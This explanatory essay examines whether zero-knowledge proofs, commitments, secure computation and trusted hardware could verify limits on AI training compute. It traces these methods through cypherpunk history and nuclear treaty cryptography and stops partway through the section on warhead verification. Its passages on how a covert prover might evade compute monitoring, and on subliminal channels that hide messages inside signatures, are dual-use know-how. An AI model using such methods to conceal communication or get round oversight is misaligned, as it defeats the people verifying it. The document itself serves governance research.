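# Zero-knowledge proofs and secure computation as tools for verifying limits on AI training

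## Compute limits and the secrets an inspection would expose

Zero-knowledge proofs and secure computation are cryptographic methods for checking a fact about someone's data without seeing the data. Cryptographers worked out the basic theory of both in the 1980s. Researchers in AI governance want to know whether these methods could show that a company or state has kept to a limit on the size of the AI models it trains, while its models, data and techniques stay secret.

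### Training compute and the thresholds in law

Limits of this kind count *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: roughly, one addition or multiplication. (Chip makers also write "FLOPS" for operations per second, a measure of speed. A limit on training counts the operations themselves, however long they take.)

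Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a language model released in July 2024, shows how much computation a large training run takes. It has 405 billion weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, two to run the model on the token and four to work out how each weight should change. Multiplying the three figures gives about 3.8×10^25 operations (FLOP). One chip doing 400 trillion operations a second would take about 3,000 years to do that many, and 16,000 such chips would take a little over two months.

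Governments count operations because more training compute has tended to produce more capable models, and because a developer knows at least roughly how many operations it will use before training begins. The *Summary* of verification methods from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants states to agree to halt or limit AI development, describes training compute as a useful but imperfect proxy for capability. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with some mechanism for updating the number.

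The EU's AI Act has the lower of the two main thresholds now in law. Under *Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk, official text as of July 2026), a general-purpose model is presumed to belong to the "systemic risk" class once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B used nearly four times that amount. The European Commission can change the threshold as technology changes. Under the Act's recitals, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the total includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Anyone checking the figure would therefore have to add up several jobs, some of which may have run months apart.

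The usual US threshold is 10^26 FLOP, the level at which President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required reporting. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then it had inspired the thresholds in a number of American bills, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. California adopted its law, SB 53, in September 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act in December and amended it in March 2026 to match California's, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. California's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, according to *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. Its compute count, like the EU's, includes fine-tuning. Illinois has since passed its own frontier-AI law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the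 Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

These laws impose duties, such as publishing safety practices and reporting serious incidents, on anyone who trains a larger model, but none of them forbids the training. The term *compute limit* here covers both bans and duties that apply above a stated number of FLOP.

All of them depend on developers to report honestly. In the EU, the provider must notify the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, write that enforcement rests on self-reporting because nobody has a technical means of verifying a training run. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also says that self-reporting is no replacement for outside verification. Inside one country, self-reporting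 may be tolerable for a while, because a company that lies to its regulator risks fines and its own employees may report it. It is harder to rely on between two rival states, which have no court above them and few whistleblowers they would believe.

As of early December 2026, no international agreement limits training compute. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). When they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump argued that rules might slow innovation, while Xi wanted humans to keep control of the technology, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They did agree that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced afterwards in AsiaOne's *Trump,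 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), but that agreement does not limit the size of training runs. An international compute limit is still hypothetical, though the prospect of one has driven much of the research on verification.

### What a verifier needs and a prover hides

The *prover* is the lab or state that must show it kept the rule, and the *verifier* is the regulator, rival lab or rival state that it must convince. The verifier cannot measure training compute from outside a data centre. A power meter shows roughly how much work the data centre did last month, but not whether that work was training one enormous model, training forty small ones, or answering customers' questions.

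To confirm a figure like Llama's, a verifier would want evidence of how many weights the model has and how many tokens it was trained on. The direct evidence is the weights, the data and the training code. Meta had little to lose by showing Llama's weights, since it published them, but most leading labs guard theirs because anyone who copies them gets the model without paying to train it. The data may be licensed or private, and the code contains techniques for getting more out of the same chips.

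Harack (2026) writes in *AI Verification* that states fear other states will find weaknesses in their industrial or military systems, and companies fear competitors will learn the insights behind their lead. Harack adds that the verifier may have secrets too. A test of whether a model knows how to build a biological weapon may contain such knowledge, and a prover who has seen the test can train a model to pass it.

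Lawyers know the general problem. Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues (2022), in *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, give the name "verification dilemma" to any choice between disclosing more than the fact in question and disclosing nothing, and so losing whatever the proof would have bought. One of their cases is TargetSmart, a political data firm that handed source code and client information to a prospective investor during due diligence. According to TargetSmart's later complaint, the investor represented its chief competitor and leaked the material to it. TargetSmart had a non-disclosure agreement, but such a contract only offers damages after the harm, if the injured party can prove the breach. A state whose weights had leaked through an inspector would not have even that remedy. (Nuclear inspectors face a close relative of this problem with warhead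 designs.)

### Shavit's statement of the problem

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gave the first full statement of the problem for AI training. Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model. The paper covers both a government overseeing companies on its territory and states overseeing one another. Shavit looks for the least a verifier could require of a prover and still expose a violation with high probability.

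Shavit assumes a "covert adversary", a prover that may gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. This makes verification easier, because the system only has to make secret cheating too likely to be discovered, and does not have to stop a state from openly leaving an agreement. But Shavit also assumes a capable prover, which may have government hackers and may tamper with hardware, software or the supply chain. The scheme must be cheap as well, and carry little risk of leaking weights, training data or hyperparameters (the settings a developer chooses for a run, such as how fast the weights change).

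Total training compute is the simplest property a verifier might check this way. Shavit lists others, including whether the data contained code for cyberattacks, what share of the training used reinforcement learning, and how the finished model scores on agreed tests. A rule could also combine these properties, for instance by capping the test scores of any model that received more than a certain amount of one kind of training.

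What makes all this hard is that the prover has to establish a negative. Showing one modest training run to an inspector proves nothing about a second, larger run next door. Shavit's approach is to make the prover account for what its chips were doing, in three layers:

- On each chip, built-in software occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory, as a fingerprint of the training under way.
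- At the data centre, the prover keeps a transcript of every training run, with its data, hyperparameters and intermediate versions of the weights. Inspectors choose chips at random, and for each snapshot they find the prover must supply a transcript that would really have produced it.
- In the supply chain, the countries that make the chips track them, so that nobody can build up an undeclared stock.

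Random sampling keeps the inspectors' work manageable. Suppose a forbidden run used 1 per cent of the prover's chips. A random sample of 300 chips would miss every chip used in that run with probability 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. For a sample of 500, the probability falls below 1 per cent. These odds hold only if the verifier knows about every chip, which is why the third layer is needed.

Shavit acknowledges that hundreds of thousands of chips had already been sold by 2023, many without the security features the plan needs, and that a patient developer can do smaller training runs on consumer hardware. The system would therefore miss training runs below a certain size. The paper offers a high-level design, which Shavit expected others to revise, and a list of open problems.

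Shavit's paper reviewed existing work on secure training and on proofs about neural networks, and ruled it out for large runs because the efficiency penalty was too great. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarises the paper's fallback as a neutral computing cluster that both parties trust, where they carry out the checks together. This makes the plan workable in theory, but two rivals must then trust a machine instead of relying on a mathematical guarantee. Peigné and colleagues dispute the verdict on zero-knowledge proofs and attribute the impracticality to the way people have tried to build them.

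*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a Safe AI Forum paper, sorts the available methods into three complementary families: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. The names suggest that audits, site visits and whistleblowers belong to oversight, zero-knowledge proofs to proof, and chips that report on their own activity to infrastructure. Shavit's 2023 plan draws on all three. Shih and colleagues caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity.

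### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

Nearly every scheme needs a way to stop the prover from rewriting its records later. The basic tool is the *hash function*, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly recover an unknown file from its string, or find two files that share a string.

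A hash function lets a lab make a *commitment*, a short published value that fixes some data without revealing it. Bamberger and colleagues compare a commitment to a locked box. The lab writes its data on paper, locks the paper in the box and hands over the box but keeps the key. The commitment is *binding* because the lab can no longer change the paper, and *hiding* because the recipient cannot read it until the lab gives up the key.

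A bare hash is binding but may not hide the data. If a lab publishes the hash of the number of chips it used, a rival can hash every whole number up to a million and see which one matches. The lab can prevent this by adding a long random string to the data before hashing. To open the commitment, the lab reveals both the data and the random string, and anyone can repeat the hash and compare the result with the published one.

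Training records are enormous, and a verifier will usually want to look at only a few. A *Merkle tree* allows this. Suppose a lab has four snapshots of a model in training, A, B, C and D. It makes a commitment to each, giving four short values a, b, c and d. It hashes a and b together to get one value, c and d together to get another, and then hashes those two to get a single value, the root:

root = H( H(a, b), H(c, d) )

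The lab publishes only the root. Months later, the verifier asks for snapshot C. The lab hands over C with its random string, plus d and H(a, b). The verifier computes c from the snapshot, combines it with d, combines the result with H(a, b), and checks that the outcome equals the published root. If the lab has altered C since publishing the root, the two will not match. The verifier can do this check without seeing A, B or D.

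The saving grows quickly with the number of items. Checking one item among a million takes about 20 extra hashes, and one among a billion about 30. But a root guarantees only that the records haven't changed since the lab published it. A lab could commit to invented records, so the verifier still needs some way to tell whether the records describe real training.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing beyond that. Cryptographers first described the idea in 1985. Three properties define it:

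- *Completeness*: if the statement is true and both sides follow the procedure, the verifier accepts.
- *Soundness*: if the statement is false, the verifier accepts with only negligible probability, even when the prover cheats.
- *Zero knowledge*: the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true, even when the verifier cheats.

Bamberger and colleagues illustrate all three with a story about a walk in the forest. A man boasts to his friend, a mathematician, that he can count the needles on a pine tree at a glance. She doubts it. While he looks away, she pulls off a handful of needles and hides them in her fist. He looks at the tree again and tells her how many are missing, and she counts the needles in her hand to check his answer.

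If he has the gift he will always be right, so the test is complete. If he is bluffing he has to guess. If the handful is equally likely to hold any number of needles from 1 to 100, he has a one in a hundred chance of guessing right once and a one in a million chance of doing so three times in a row. She never learns how many needles are on the tree, because he tells her only the number in her hand, which she could count herself. The formal definition uses the same idea and calls a procedure zero-knowledge if the verifier could have produced everything she saw without the prover.

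A prover can use a commitment to fix a digital secret in place while keeping it hidden. One of the earliest general methods for zero-knowledge proofs, from 1986, uses a network of points joined by lines. The prover claims to know a way of colouring the points with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. In each round, the prover shuffles the names of the colours at random and sends the verifier a commitment to the colour of every point. The verifier picks one line at random, and the prover opens the two commitments at its ends. If the colours match, the verifier has caught the prover cheating. If they differ, she learns nothing about the secret colouring, because she has seen only two random colours and the prover will shuffle them again before the next round.

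If no valid colouring exists, at least one line must be bad in every round. In a network with 1,000 lines, a cheating prover therefore has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of being caught each round, and the chance of surviving 20,000 rounds is at most about two in a billion. Mathematicians can translate any checking program into such a network, so that a valid colouring exists exactly when some secret input would make the program answer "yes". A prover can therefore in principle prove anything that a computer could check using the secret data, without showing the data.

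For a compute limit, the prover might state, "I know weights, data and code that match these published commitments, and the training they describe took less than 10^26 FLOP." The proof would cover only the run behind those commitments. In a non-interactive proof, the prover publishes a single message that anyone can check at any time. This would suit an agreement with many parties, though in the standard construction they must first agree on a random string that all of them trust.

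A zero-knowledge proof in its basic form assumes that one party holds the whole secret. If several labs wanted to know the sum of their training compute without sharing their individual figures, they would need *secure multiparty computation* (MPC), a protocol that lets several parties compute a joint result while keeping their inputs private. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) relies on hardware instead. It is a protected area of a chip that isolates a program and signs a report, called an *attestation*, identifying the software it has loaded.

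## What the cypherpunks wanted from this cryptography

Using this cryptography to enforce a compute limit looks ironic, because some of its best-known early champions hoped it would make regulation impossible. Spelled out, the irony is an argument with three premises:

1. Zero-knowledge proofs, secure computation and tamper-resistant hardware are cypherpunk tools.
2. The cypherpunks meant them to defeat state regulation.
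3. Researchers now propose them as instruments of state regulation.

Researchers have proposed using these methods to check compute limits. But the cypherpunks did not invent the methods and disagreed about their purpose, so the proposals do not turn the cypherpunks' own invention against them.

The cypherpunks were a loose group of programmers, engineers and mathematicians who met in Silicon Valley and argued on an email list. Tim May, a physicist who had retired from Intel at 34, set up the list in September 1992 with Eric Hughes and Hugh Daniel (Epstein, 2018, *Tim May, Father of 'Crypto Anarchy,' Is Dead at 66*). A hundred people joined within days, and by 1997 the list had about 2,000 subscribers. Their politics ran from anarcho-capitalist to socialist, according to *Cypherpunk*, a glossary entry in the journal Internet Policy Review. They all opposed government limits on encryption,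 which US export rules treated as a munition. In the 1990s they also fought the federal government's plan for the Clipper chip, an encryption device to which the government would hold spare keys.

### May's forecast

May wrote his manifesto in mid-1988 and handed it out that summer at Crypto '88, a cryptography conference. He read it aloud at the group's founding meeting and posted it to the list two months later. In *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, May (1992) predicts that people will trade and sign contracts over untraceable networks without learning one another's legal names. He says this will "alter completely the nature of government regulation" and the power to tax. He lists "zero-knowledge interactive proof systems" and "tamper-proof boxes" that carry out cryptographic protocols among the means. He expects states to resist and grants that many of their worries will be valid, since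 extortionists and even markets for assassination will use the same networks, but he does not think this will stop the change.

Both items on May's list now appear in plans for checking compute. In the training-proof design by Peigné and colleagues, an auditor attaches a device to the data centre's network to hash the traffic between machines. They want a version of the device in tamper-evident packaging. It would help the auditor monitor the data centre, whereas May wanted his boxes to stop anyone from tracing a message.

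In *Crypto Anarchy and Virtual Communities*, May says more bluntly that strong cryptography is libertarians' means of avoiding government. He also argues that governments would lose. He treats each computer or organisation as a node and each connection as a link, and supposes that a state can make either transparent to its agents. If the state opens every link but lets people keep private computers, they will encrypt their messages before sending them, and the state will learn nothing from the open links. So it has to open nearly every node and link, including those abroad, or it will miss private dealings.

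That argument works well for messages but badly for large training runs. Anyone can encrypt an email at home, but Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips, which need a physical site and a power supply. A government can send an inspector to the site without breaking any encryption, and it would enforce a compute limit through its control over land, electricity and imported chips. The cryptography would restrict what the inspector learns, which still protects a private party from the state, much as May wanted. The drawback, from his point of view, is that this protection may persuade the lab to let the inspector in.

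May would also have objected that the schemes for proving compliance would help owners protect their secrets, as well as helping governments regulate. He looked forward to a free trade in national secrets, and compared cryptography to wire clippers that would cut down the barbed wire around intellectual property. Epstein reports that in 1987 May was already imagining an online market where someone might sell the plans of a bomber. May later developed the idea as "BlackNet". A disgruntled employee of an AI lab could use a market like that to sell the lab's model weights, and the compliance schemes exist largely to keep such secrets in.

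May left no room for a compromise of this kind. In the *CP FAQ*, the enormous document he compiled for the list, also known as the *Cyphernomicon*, he describes a fork in the road between surveillance and freedom, with "nothing in the middle". A zero-knowledge proof about a training run is a middle option, because it makes a node transparent in one respect and leaves it opaque in every other. May had included zero-knowledge proofs in his manifesto but had not explored what they made possible. Looking back six years later in a section of the FAQ, he was proud of having foreseen anonymous remailers (servers that strip the sender's name from an email), anonymous communication and systems based on reputation, but he did not mention zero-knowledge proofs.

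### Hughes and selective disclosure

May said he did not speak for the group, and the other famous cypherpunk text, Hughes's *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*, dated 9 March 1993, is quite different. Hughes begins by distinguishing a private matter, which you don't want the whole world to know, from a secret one, which you don't want anybody to know. He therefore defines privacy as "the power to selectively reveal oneself to the world". He argues that each party to a transaction should learn only what that transaction requires. When he buys a magazine with cash, the clerk doesn't need to know who he is. His email provider needs to know where to deliver a message and how much he owes, but not what he wrote.

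A zero-knowledge check on training compute follows this rule almost exactly. The regulator needs to know only whether the lab's total is below the limit, and the lab could prove that without disclosing the total itself, the weights or the data.

A compute limit conflicts with Hughes's next condition, that people reveal themselves "when desired and only when desired", because a lab that declines to prove its compliance will be treated as a violator. The lab can choose how much to reveal, but it has to reveal something. Hughes was also writing mostly about hiding identity, whereas a verifier of AI training must know exactly whose data centre it is checking. And he wanted to protect people from "governments, corporations, or other large, faceless organizations", which he did not expect to grant privacy as a gift. In a compute agreement, those organizations would be the provers, and the cryptography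 would protect their secrets.

In his manifesto, Hughes attacks the regulation of cryptography, but he does not argue against regulating industry in general. He adds that privacy will spread only as part of a social contract. It would be a stretch to cite him against a limit on training runs.

May was less unusual in opposing the state. *Cypherpunk* cites research by Isadora Hellegren, who found that the movement generally defined freedom in opposition to the state. John Gilmore, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told a conference in 1991 that he wanted private communication guaranteed "with physics and mathematics, not with laws". The second premise is therefore true of May and roughly true of the movement's mood, but it is too strong as a description of what all cypherpunks wanted.

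### The university origins

The first premise is even weaker. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali of MIT and Charles Rackoff of the University of Toronto introduced zero-knowledge proofs in 1985, seven years before the mailing list existed. They wanted to know how much a proof reveals besides the truth of the statement. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff 1989), the journal version of their paper, uses the example of a network of points joined by lines. Suppose you claim that some round trip visits every point exactly once. The obvious proof is to show the route, but this reveals the whole route to a listener who only needed to know whether one exists.

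Their alternative was an exchange of questions and answers with a tiny risk of error. In the 1985 version, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a risk of about 1 in 2^n for a statement n bits long, which is less than 1 in 10^30 for a 100-bit statement.

The early zero-knowledge proofs all covered a narrow class of problems in number theory. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson removed that restriction in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, using the three-colour game described earlier and assuming that secure encryption exists. Claims about a training run are messier than these problems, so proving them in zero knowledge depends on this result.

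Secure multiparty computation also came from academic research, not from the cypherpunks. In 1982 Andrew Yao posed the problem of two millionaires who want to find out which of them is richer without telling each other what they own. In 1987 Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson extended the idea to any number of parties and any joint calculation, provided that most of the parties follow the rules. May acknowledged the academic origins in his manifesto, writing that the technology had existed in theory for a decade and that activity had centered on academic conferences, which the National Security Agency monitored closely. By then, scientists at American weapons laboratories had been working on cryptography for arms treaties for years.

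### Chaum

The cryptographer David Chaum linked the universities to the movement. His dissertation, which the Nakamoto Institute dates to June 1982, was about computer systems that "mutually suspicious groups" could all trust, a phrase that would also fit the parties to an AI treaty. Epstein reports that in 1987 May was looking for an untraceable form of payment and dug out a magazine article that Chaum had published two years earlier. May later called reading it "an epiphany", although he thought the scheme had deep flaws.

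Chaum (1985), in *Security Without Identification*, warned that computers were making possible a "dossier society", in which anyone with access to records of ordinary purchases could infer how a person lived and whom they knew. He proposed that each person use a different pseudonym with every organisation, so that organisations could not match their files.

One of his illustrations is a small multiparty computation. Two friends take you to dinner, and the waiter announces that one of the three of you has already paid. The friends want you to learn whether it was one of them, but not which one. They flip a coin behind a menu, where you can't see it, and each says how it landed, except that a friend who paid says the opposite. If the two answers match, neither friend paid, so you did. If the answers differ, one of the friends paid, and you can't tell which, because heads and tails were equally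 likely.

The coin gives a number k, which is 0 for heads and 1 for tails. The friend who did not pay says k, and the friend who did says 1 − k. Their answers add up to 1 whatever k is, so the coin hides what each answer means without affecting the total. Chaum shows how to extend the method to more people and longer messages, and no amount of computing power can break it.

Chaum's politics differed from May's. Chaum worried about fraud against organisations as well as snooping by them. His system would limit each person to one pseudonym per organisation and hold people responsible for abuses under any of their pseudonyms. It would also let someone carry a certificate from one organisation to another without either being able to link the two accounts. A person could thus show an institution that they met its conditions without revealing their whole file. A lab showing that it had kept to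 a compute limit would do nearly the same thing. May credited Chaum with the key concepts but said he was not claiming that Chaum agreed with his conclusions.

Chaum objected that cash machines and chip cards were sealed devices that belonged to the organisation and that customers simply had to trust. He wanted people to carry a small computer that they could buy or build themselves and that kept no secrets from its owner. A sealed device that an auditor installs in someone else's data centre is closer to the arrangement he wanted to replace than to the one he proposed, although a lab with its own engineers is in a stronger position than a customer at a cash machine.

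### What blockchains added

The cypherpunks' successors did a good deal to make these methods usable, though the cypherpunks did not invent them. Bitcoin appeared in 2008, and Epstein traces its main components to discussions on the mailing list. May had told the group about a system by Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta for proving when a digital document existed, a primitive forerunner of the blockchain.

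Bitcoin turned out to be a poor tool for privacy, because its ledger shows every payment to everyone. Buterin, Illum and colleagues (2024), in *Blockchain privacy and regulatory compliance*, describe how developers tried to repair this, first by having small groups of users mix their coins together and then, with the Zerocash design of 2014 and the currency Zcash that followed, by using zero-knowledge proofs. In simplified form, the owner of a coin holds a secret number s and derives two public values from it:

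coin ID = hash(s + 1)

spending tag = hash(s + 2)

The network keeps all the coin IDs in a Merkle tree. To spend a coin, the owner publishes the coin's spending tag and a zero-knowledge proof that they know a secret that produces both the tag and a coin ID in the tree. The network checks the proof and rejects any tag that has been used before, so nobody can spend a coin twice. The proof doesn't reveal which coin was spent. A lab would use the same parts (hashes, a Merkle root and a proof about hidden data) to prove something about hidden training records.

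Zcash needed proofs that were short and quick to check, called SNARKs. Short proofs then became useful on other blockchains for reasons that had little to do with privacy. On Ethereum, the largest blockchain for running programs, every computer that validates a new block has to repeat all the transactions in it. A zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, can prove that an ordinary program ran correctly, so one participant can do the work and the rest can check a proof, as DL News explains. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, now rates the performance of zkVMs as "production-quality". He says in The Block's *Vitalik Buterin puts privacy and quantum resistance front and center* (2026) that SNARKs were nowhere near mature enough for such plans in earlier years.

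A verifier of AI training needs a proof that hides the lab's data, as a Zcash payment hides the coin, and that takes far less computing to check than the computation it describes, as proofs on Ethereum do.

Work on verifying AI uses tools and research from cryptocurrency. Peigné and colleagues use RISC Zero, a zkVM from the blockchain industry, as their reference implementation, though they say their design does not depend on it. ZKML, an earlier system for proving what a neural network computed, runs on halo2, which Zcash's developers wrote. Eli Ben-Sasson and Alessandro Chiesa, who wrote Zerocash with five others, also wrote theoretical papers that Peigné and colleagues cite. Cryptocurrency is often said to have paid for fast proofs, and the industry's money probably did matter a great deal. However, the evidence here shows demand and shared researchers more clearly than it shows who funded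 what, and university research continued throughout.

### An earlier turn towards compliance

By the time AI researchers became interested in zero-knowledge proofs, part of the blockchain world had already begun using them to satisfy regulators. May hated the broader trend of complying with regulators. In his last published interview, in 2018, he complained about bitcoin exchanges with "draconian rules" for checking customers' identities, and guessed that Bitcoin's inventor would "barf".

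The clearest case is Privacy Pools, a 2023 proposal that responded to problems with Tornado Cash. This Ethereum service let people deposit coins from one address and withdraw them to another with no visible link between the two. Both honest people and North Korean hackers used it, and the US Treasury sanctioned it in 2022, then lifted the sanctions in 2025. Honest users had no good way to show that their money was clean. Buterin wrote the paper with academics from Basel, the developer Ameen Soleimani, and, unusually for cypherpunk work, Jacob Illum of Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency for police forces and banks.

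The paper's example has five depositors. Alice, Bob, Carl and David are honest, and Eve has deposited coins that everyone knows are stolen. When Alice withdraws, she proves in zero knowledge that her coins came from one of a set of deposits that she names. The set must include her own deposit, or the proof will fail. A larger set hides her better, but she leaves out Eve's deposit because she wants shops and exchanges to accept her money. Bob, Carl and David do the same. Eve can't leave out her own deposit, so her set has to contain all five, and everyone can work out which withdrawal is hers.

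Buterin and colleagues insist that the proofs stay voluntary. They reject any back door for the police, arguing that an institution that deserves trust today may not deserve it later, and that a privileged key attracts people who want to misuse it. The cypherpunks had raised similar objections to the Clipper chip. *Privacy Pools*, a page on the scheme by Ethereum's privacy task force (IPTF), also notes that different jurisdictions can define different sets, so the protocol does not settle whose law applies.

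Although these proofs are voluntary, once Alice, Bob, Carl and David can easily prove their innocence, anyone who stays silent looks guilty. The paper also acknowledges that if every other user chose to reveal exactly which deposit was theirs, the last user's deposit would be exposed without that user having done anything. Labs could face the same pressure, because once most were willing to give a proof, the rest would soon have to give it too, even if no law required it.

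Privacy Pools shows that people close to the cypherpunk tradition had accepted a middle position several years before the training-proof design of 2026. It is weaker evidence that the approach will work for AI, because no public ledger lists the work of every AI chip. In Privacy Pools, the blockchain already lists every deposit, so everyone can see Eve's deposit even when a proof leaves it out.

### From persons to labs and states

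The third premise is easy to defend. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, several researchers have proposed that a large training run should start only after every party to an agreement has signed for it cryptographically, which would make digital signatures a kind of licence. An article in Lawfare argues that the United States and China could use privacy-preserving computation to check each other's compliance with an AI treaty without revealing their secrets. These are still proposals, and they use cryptography to protect labs and states rather than the individuals Chaum and Hughes wanted to protect.

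"State regulation" only loosely describes a treaty, because the state is the party being inspected. Rival states are in a position similar to that of May's imagined anonymous traders, who would have to deal with strangers and could not take them to court. Gilmore wanted a guarantee from mathematics instead of laws for private conversations, but the idea also makes good sense between such states. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) take their precedents from elsewhere, chiefly nuclear arms control, where verification has developed furthest.

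University cryptographers invented these methods, and an industry with cypherpunk roots helped make zero-knowledge proofs practical. May expected and hoped that the methods would put private dealings beyond the reach of governments, but researchers now want to use them to make large organisations answerable to governments, or governments to one another. This use follows Hughes's rule about how much to disclose, but not his rule that the person disclosing should decide whether to do so.

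## Cryptography in nuclear treaty verification

By the early 1980s, American weapons scientists were designing cryptography for arms treaties. The best known is Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories who worked on how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. The United States and the Soviet Union would each place seismic sensors on the other's territory, and the sensors would send readings home to show whether the host had set off a bomb underground.

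The owner has to be sure that the host has not altered the readings. Encrypting them would help, but no government wants a sealed foreign device on its soil sending messages it can't read, since the device might be spying. The host must therefore be able to read the messages but not change them, which Simmons called "message authentication without secrecy".

*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes a solution that uses two keys. The sensor adds a fixed pattern to each reading, for instance 16 zeros after a 48-bit number, and encrypts the result with a secret key. The host holds a different key, which can decrypt messages but not create them. It decrypts each message, confirms that it contains only the reading and the zeros, and passes it on. If the host substitutes its own message, the owner will decrypt it to gibberish, which has a 1 in 2^16 (about 1 in 65,000)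 chance of ending in 16 zeros. Older ciphers use the same key to encrypt and decrypt, so a host that held the key could forge readings. To prevent this, the host would have to let each message go out unread and check it afterwards.

Treaty negotiators, meanwhile, worried that encryption would help a country cheat. SALT II, the 1979 treaty on Soviet and American long-range missiles and bombers, had a rule about telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight. Each side listened to the other's telemetry to learn what its new missiles could do. The treaty allowed encryption in general but forbade it wherever it would impede verification. (The US Senate never ratified SALT II.)

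Simmons's scheme and the telemetry rule both kept the data readable. Cryptography was accepted for showing where a message came from, but not for hiding its contents. To use a zero-knowledge proof about a training run, a verifier would have to go further and accept a conclusion without reading the evidence.

### The subliminal channel

In 1978 the United States was considering a plan to let the Soviet Union count American Minuteman missiles without learning their locations, as Simmons recounts in *The history of subliminal channels* (1998). There were to be 1,000 silos, and according to ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), only 100 would hold missiles. Trucks would keep moving missiles and dummies between the silos, so that a surprise attack would have to hit all 1,000. A sealed unit in each silo, with a cryptographic module built by the Soviets,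 would report "missile" or "no missile". The Soviets would query every silo and check that no more than 100 reported "missile". Verifying a compute limit raises a similar problem, because the verifier needs to know the total and the prover wants to hide its breakdown.

Simmons noticed that the signed answers could carry a second message. Suppose the unit has two secret encryption keys instead of one, and that a message encrypted with either key decrypts to the same text under the host's key. The Americans decrypt an answer and see only "missile". The Soviets know both secret keys, so they can tell which one the unit used and read that choice as a 0 or a 1. Ten such bits are enough to identify one silo among up to 1,024. Simmons called this a *subliminal channel*.

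Many digital signature schemes allow such a channel because the signer has to pick a random number for each signature. *The Newton Channel*, by Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues, explains how to exploit this in a common scheme called ElGamal. The signer tries random numbers until the signature contains the ten bits to be sent, which takes about a thousand attempts. The signature is valid and looks like any other. Simmons showed that a signer who also shares the signing key with the receiver can hide as much information in the signature as the message carries openly.

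It isn't clear how much the attack threatened the missile plan. The National Security Agency accepted that the attack worked in theory but thought it easy to prevent, according to ScienceBlogs, and the United States dropped the plan because of its cost. One of the blog's readers doubts that SALT II called for any cut in Minutemen and suspects that Simmons confused them with a later missile, the MX, though the mathematics holds either way.

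The cypherpunks knew about this work. *Subliminal Channels in the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)* (1993), a post to their mailing list, says that several members had received a Simmons preprint in an unmarked envelope, with a note claiming that he had resigned from Sandia over it. People who knew him denied this. The DSA was the US government's signature standard. Anderson and colleagues found that it closes a large channel that ElGamal leaves open, although critics had suspected its designers of making room for hidden messages.

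In *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, presented at the Eurocrypt conference, Desmedt (1988) proposed a way to block the channel. The host country acts as an "active warden" that alters the messages as they pass instead of only reading them. The scheme uses a zero-knowledge proof. In simplified form, the sensor proves that it knows a secret number s, whose square v is public. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large number, which makes square roots infeasible to find.

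1. The sensor picks a random number t and sends t².
2. The receiver replies with a random bit.
3. If the bit is 0, the sensor answers t. If it is 1, the sensor answers t × s.
4. The receiver squares the answer and checks that the result is t² or t² × v, depending on the bit.

An impostor can prepare for either bit but not for both, so it fails half the time. A dishonest sensor, however, could encode a secret message in its choice of t. To prevent this, the host picks its own random number u, multiplies t² by u² before passing it on, and later multiplies the sensor's answer by u. The receiver's check still works because both sides of the equation gain a factor of u². But the receiver sees only t × u, which is random whatever the sensor chose for t.

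Desmedt's full version ties this exchange to the particular message and uses commitments to stop the receiver from hiding messages in its questions. Signals outside the digital text, such as slight variations in timing, need a separate remedy, and the host has to take part in every exchange. Still, a cryptographer had published a zero-knowledge method for treaty monitoring by 1988.

### The warhead protocol

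Treaties have generally counted missiles and bombers rather than the warheads they carry. If a future treaty required states to dismantle individual warheads, inspectors would need to confirm that each warhead was real, but the host state would refuse to reveal its design.

For a long time the main approach was an *information barrier*, a computer that takes the secret measurements and shows only a green or a red light. The host must be sure that it leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure that the light reflects a real measurement. Philippe, Barak and Glaser, in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, point out that the host usually ends up supplying the equipment. This reassures the host, but the inspector has to rely on a machine that the host built and won't let her open afterwards.

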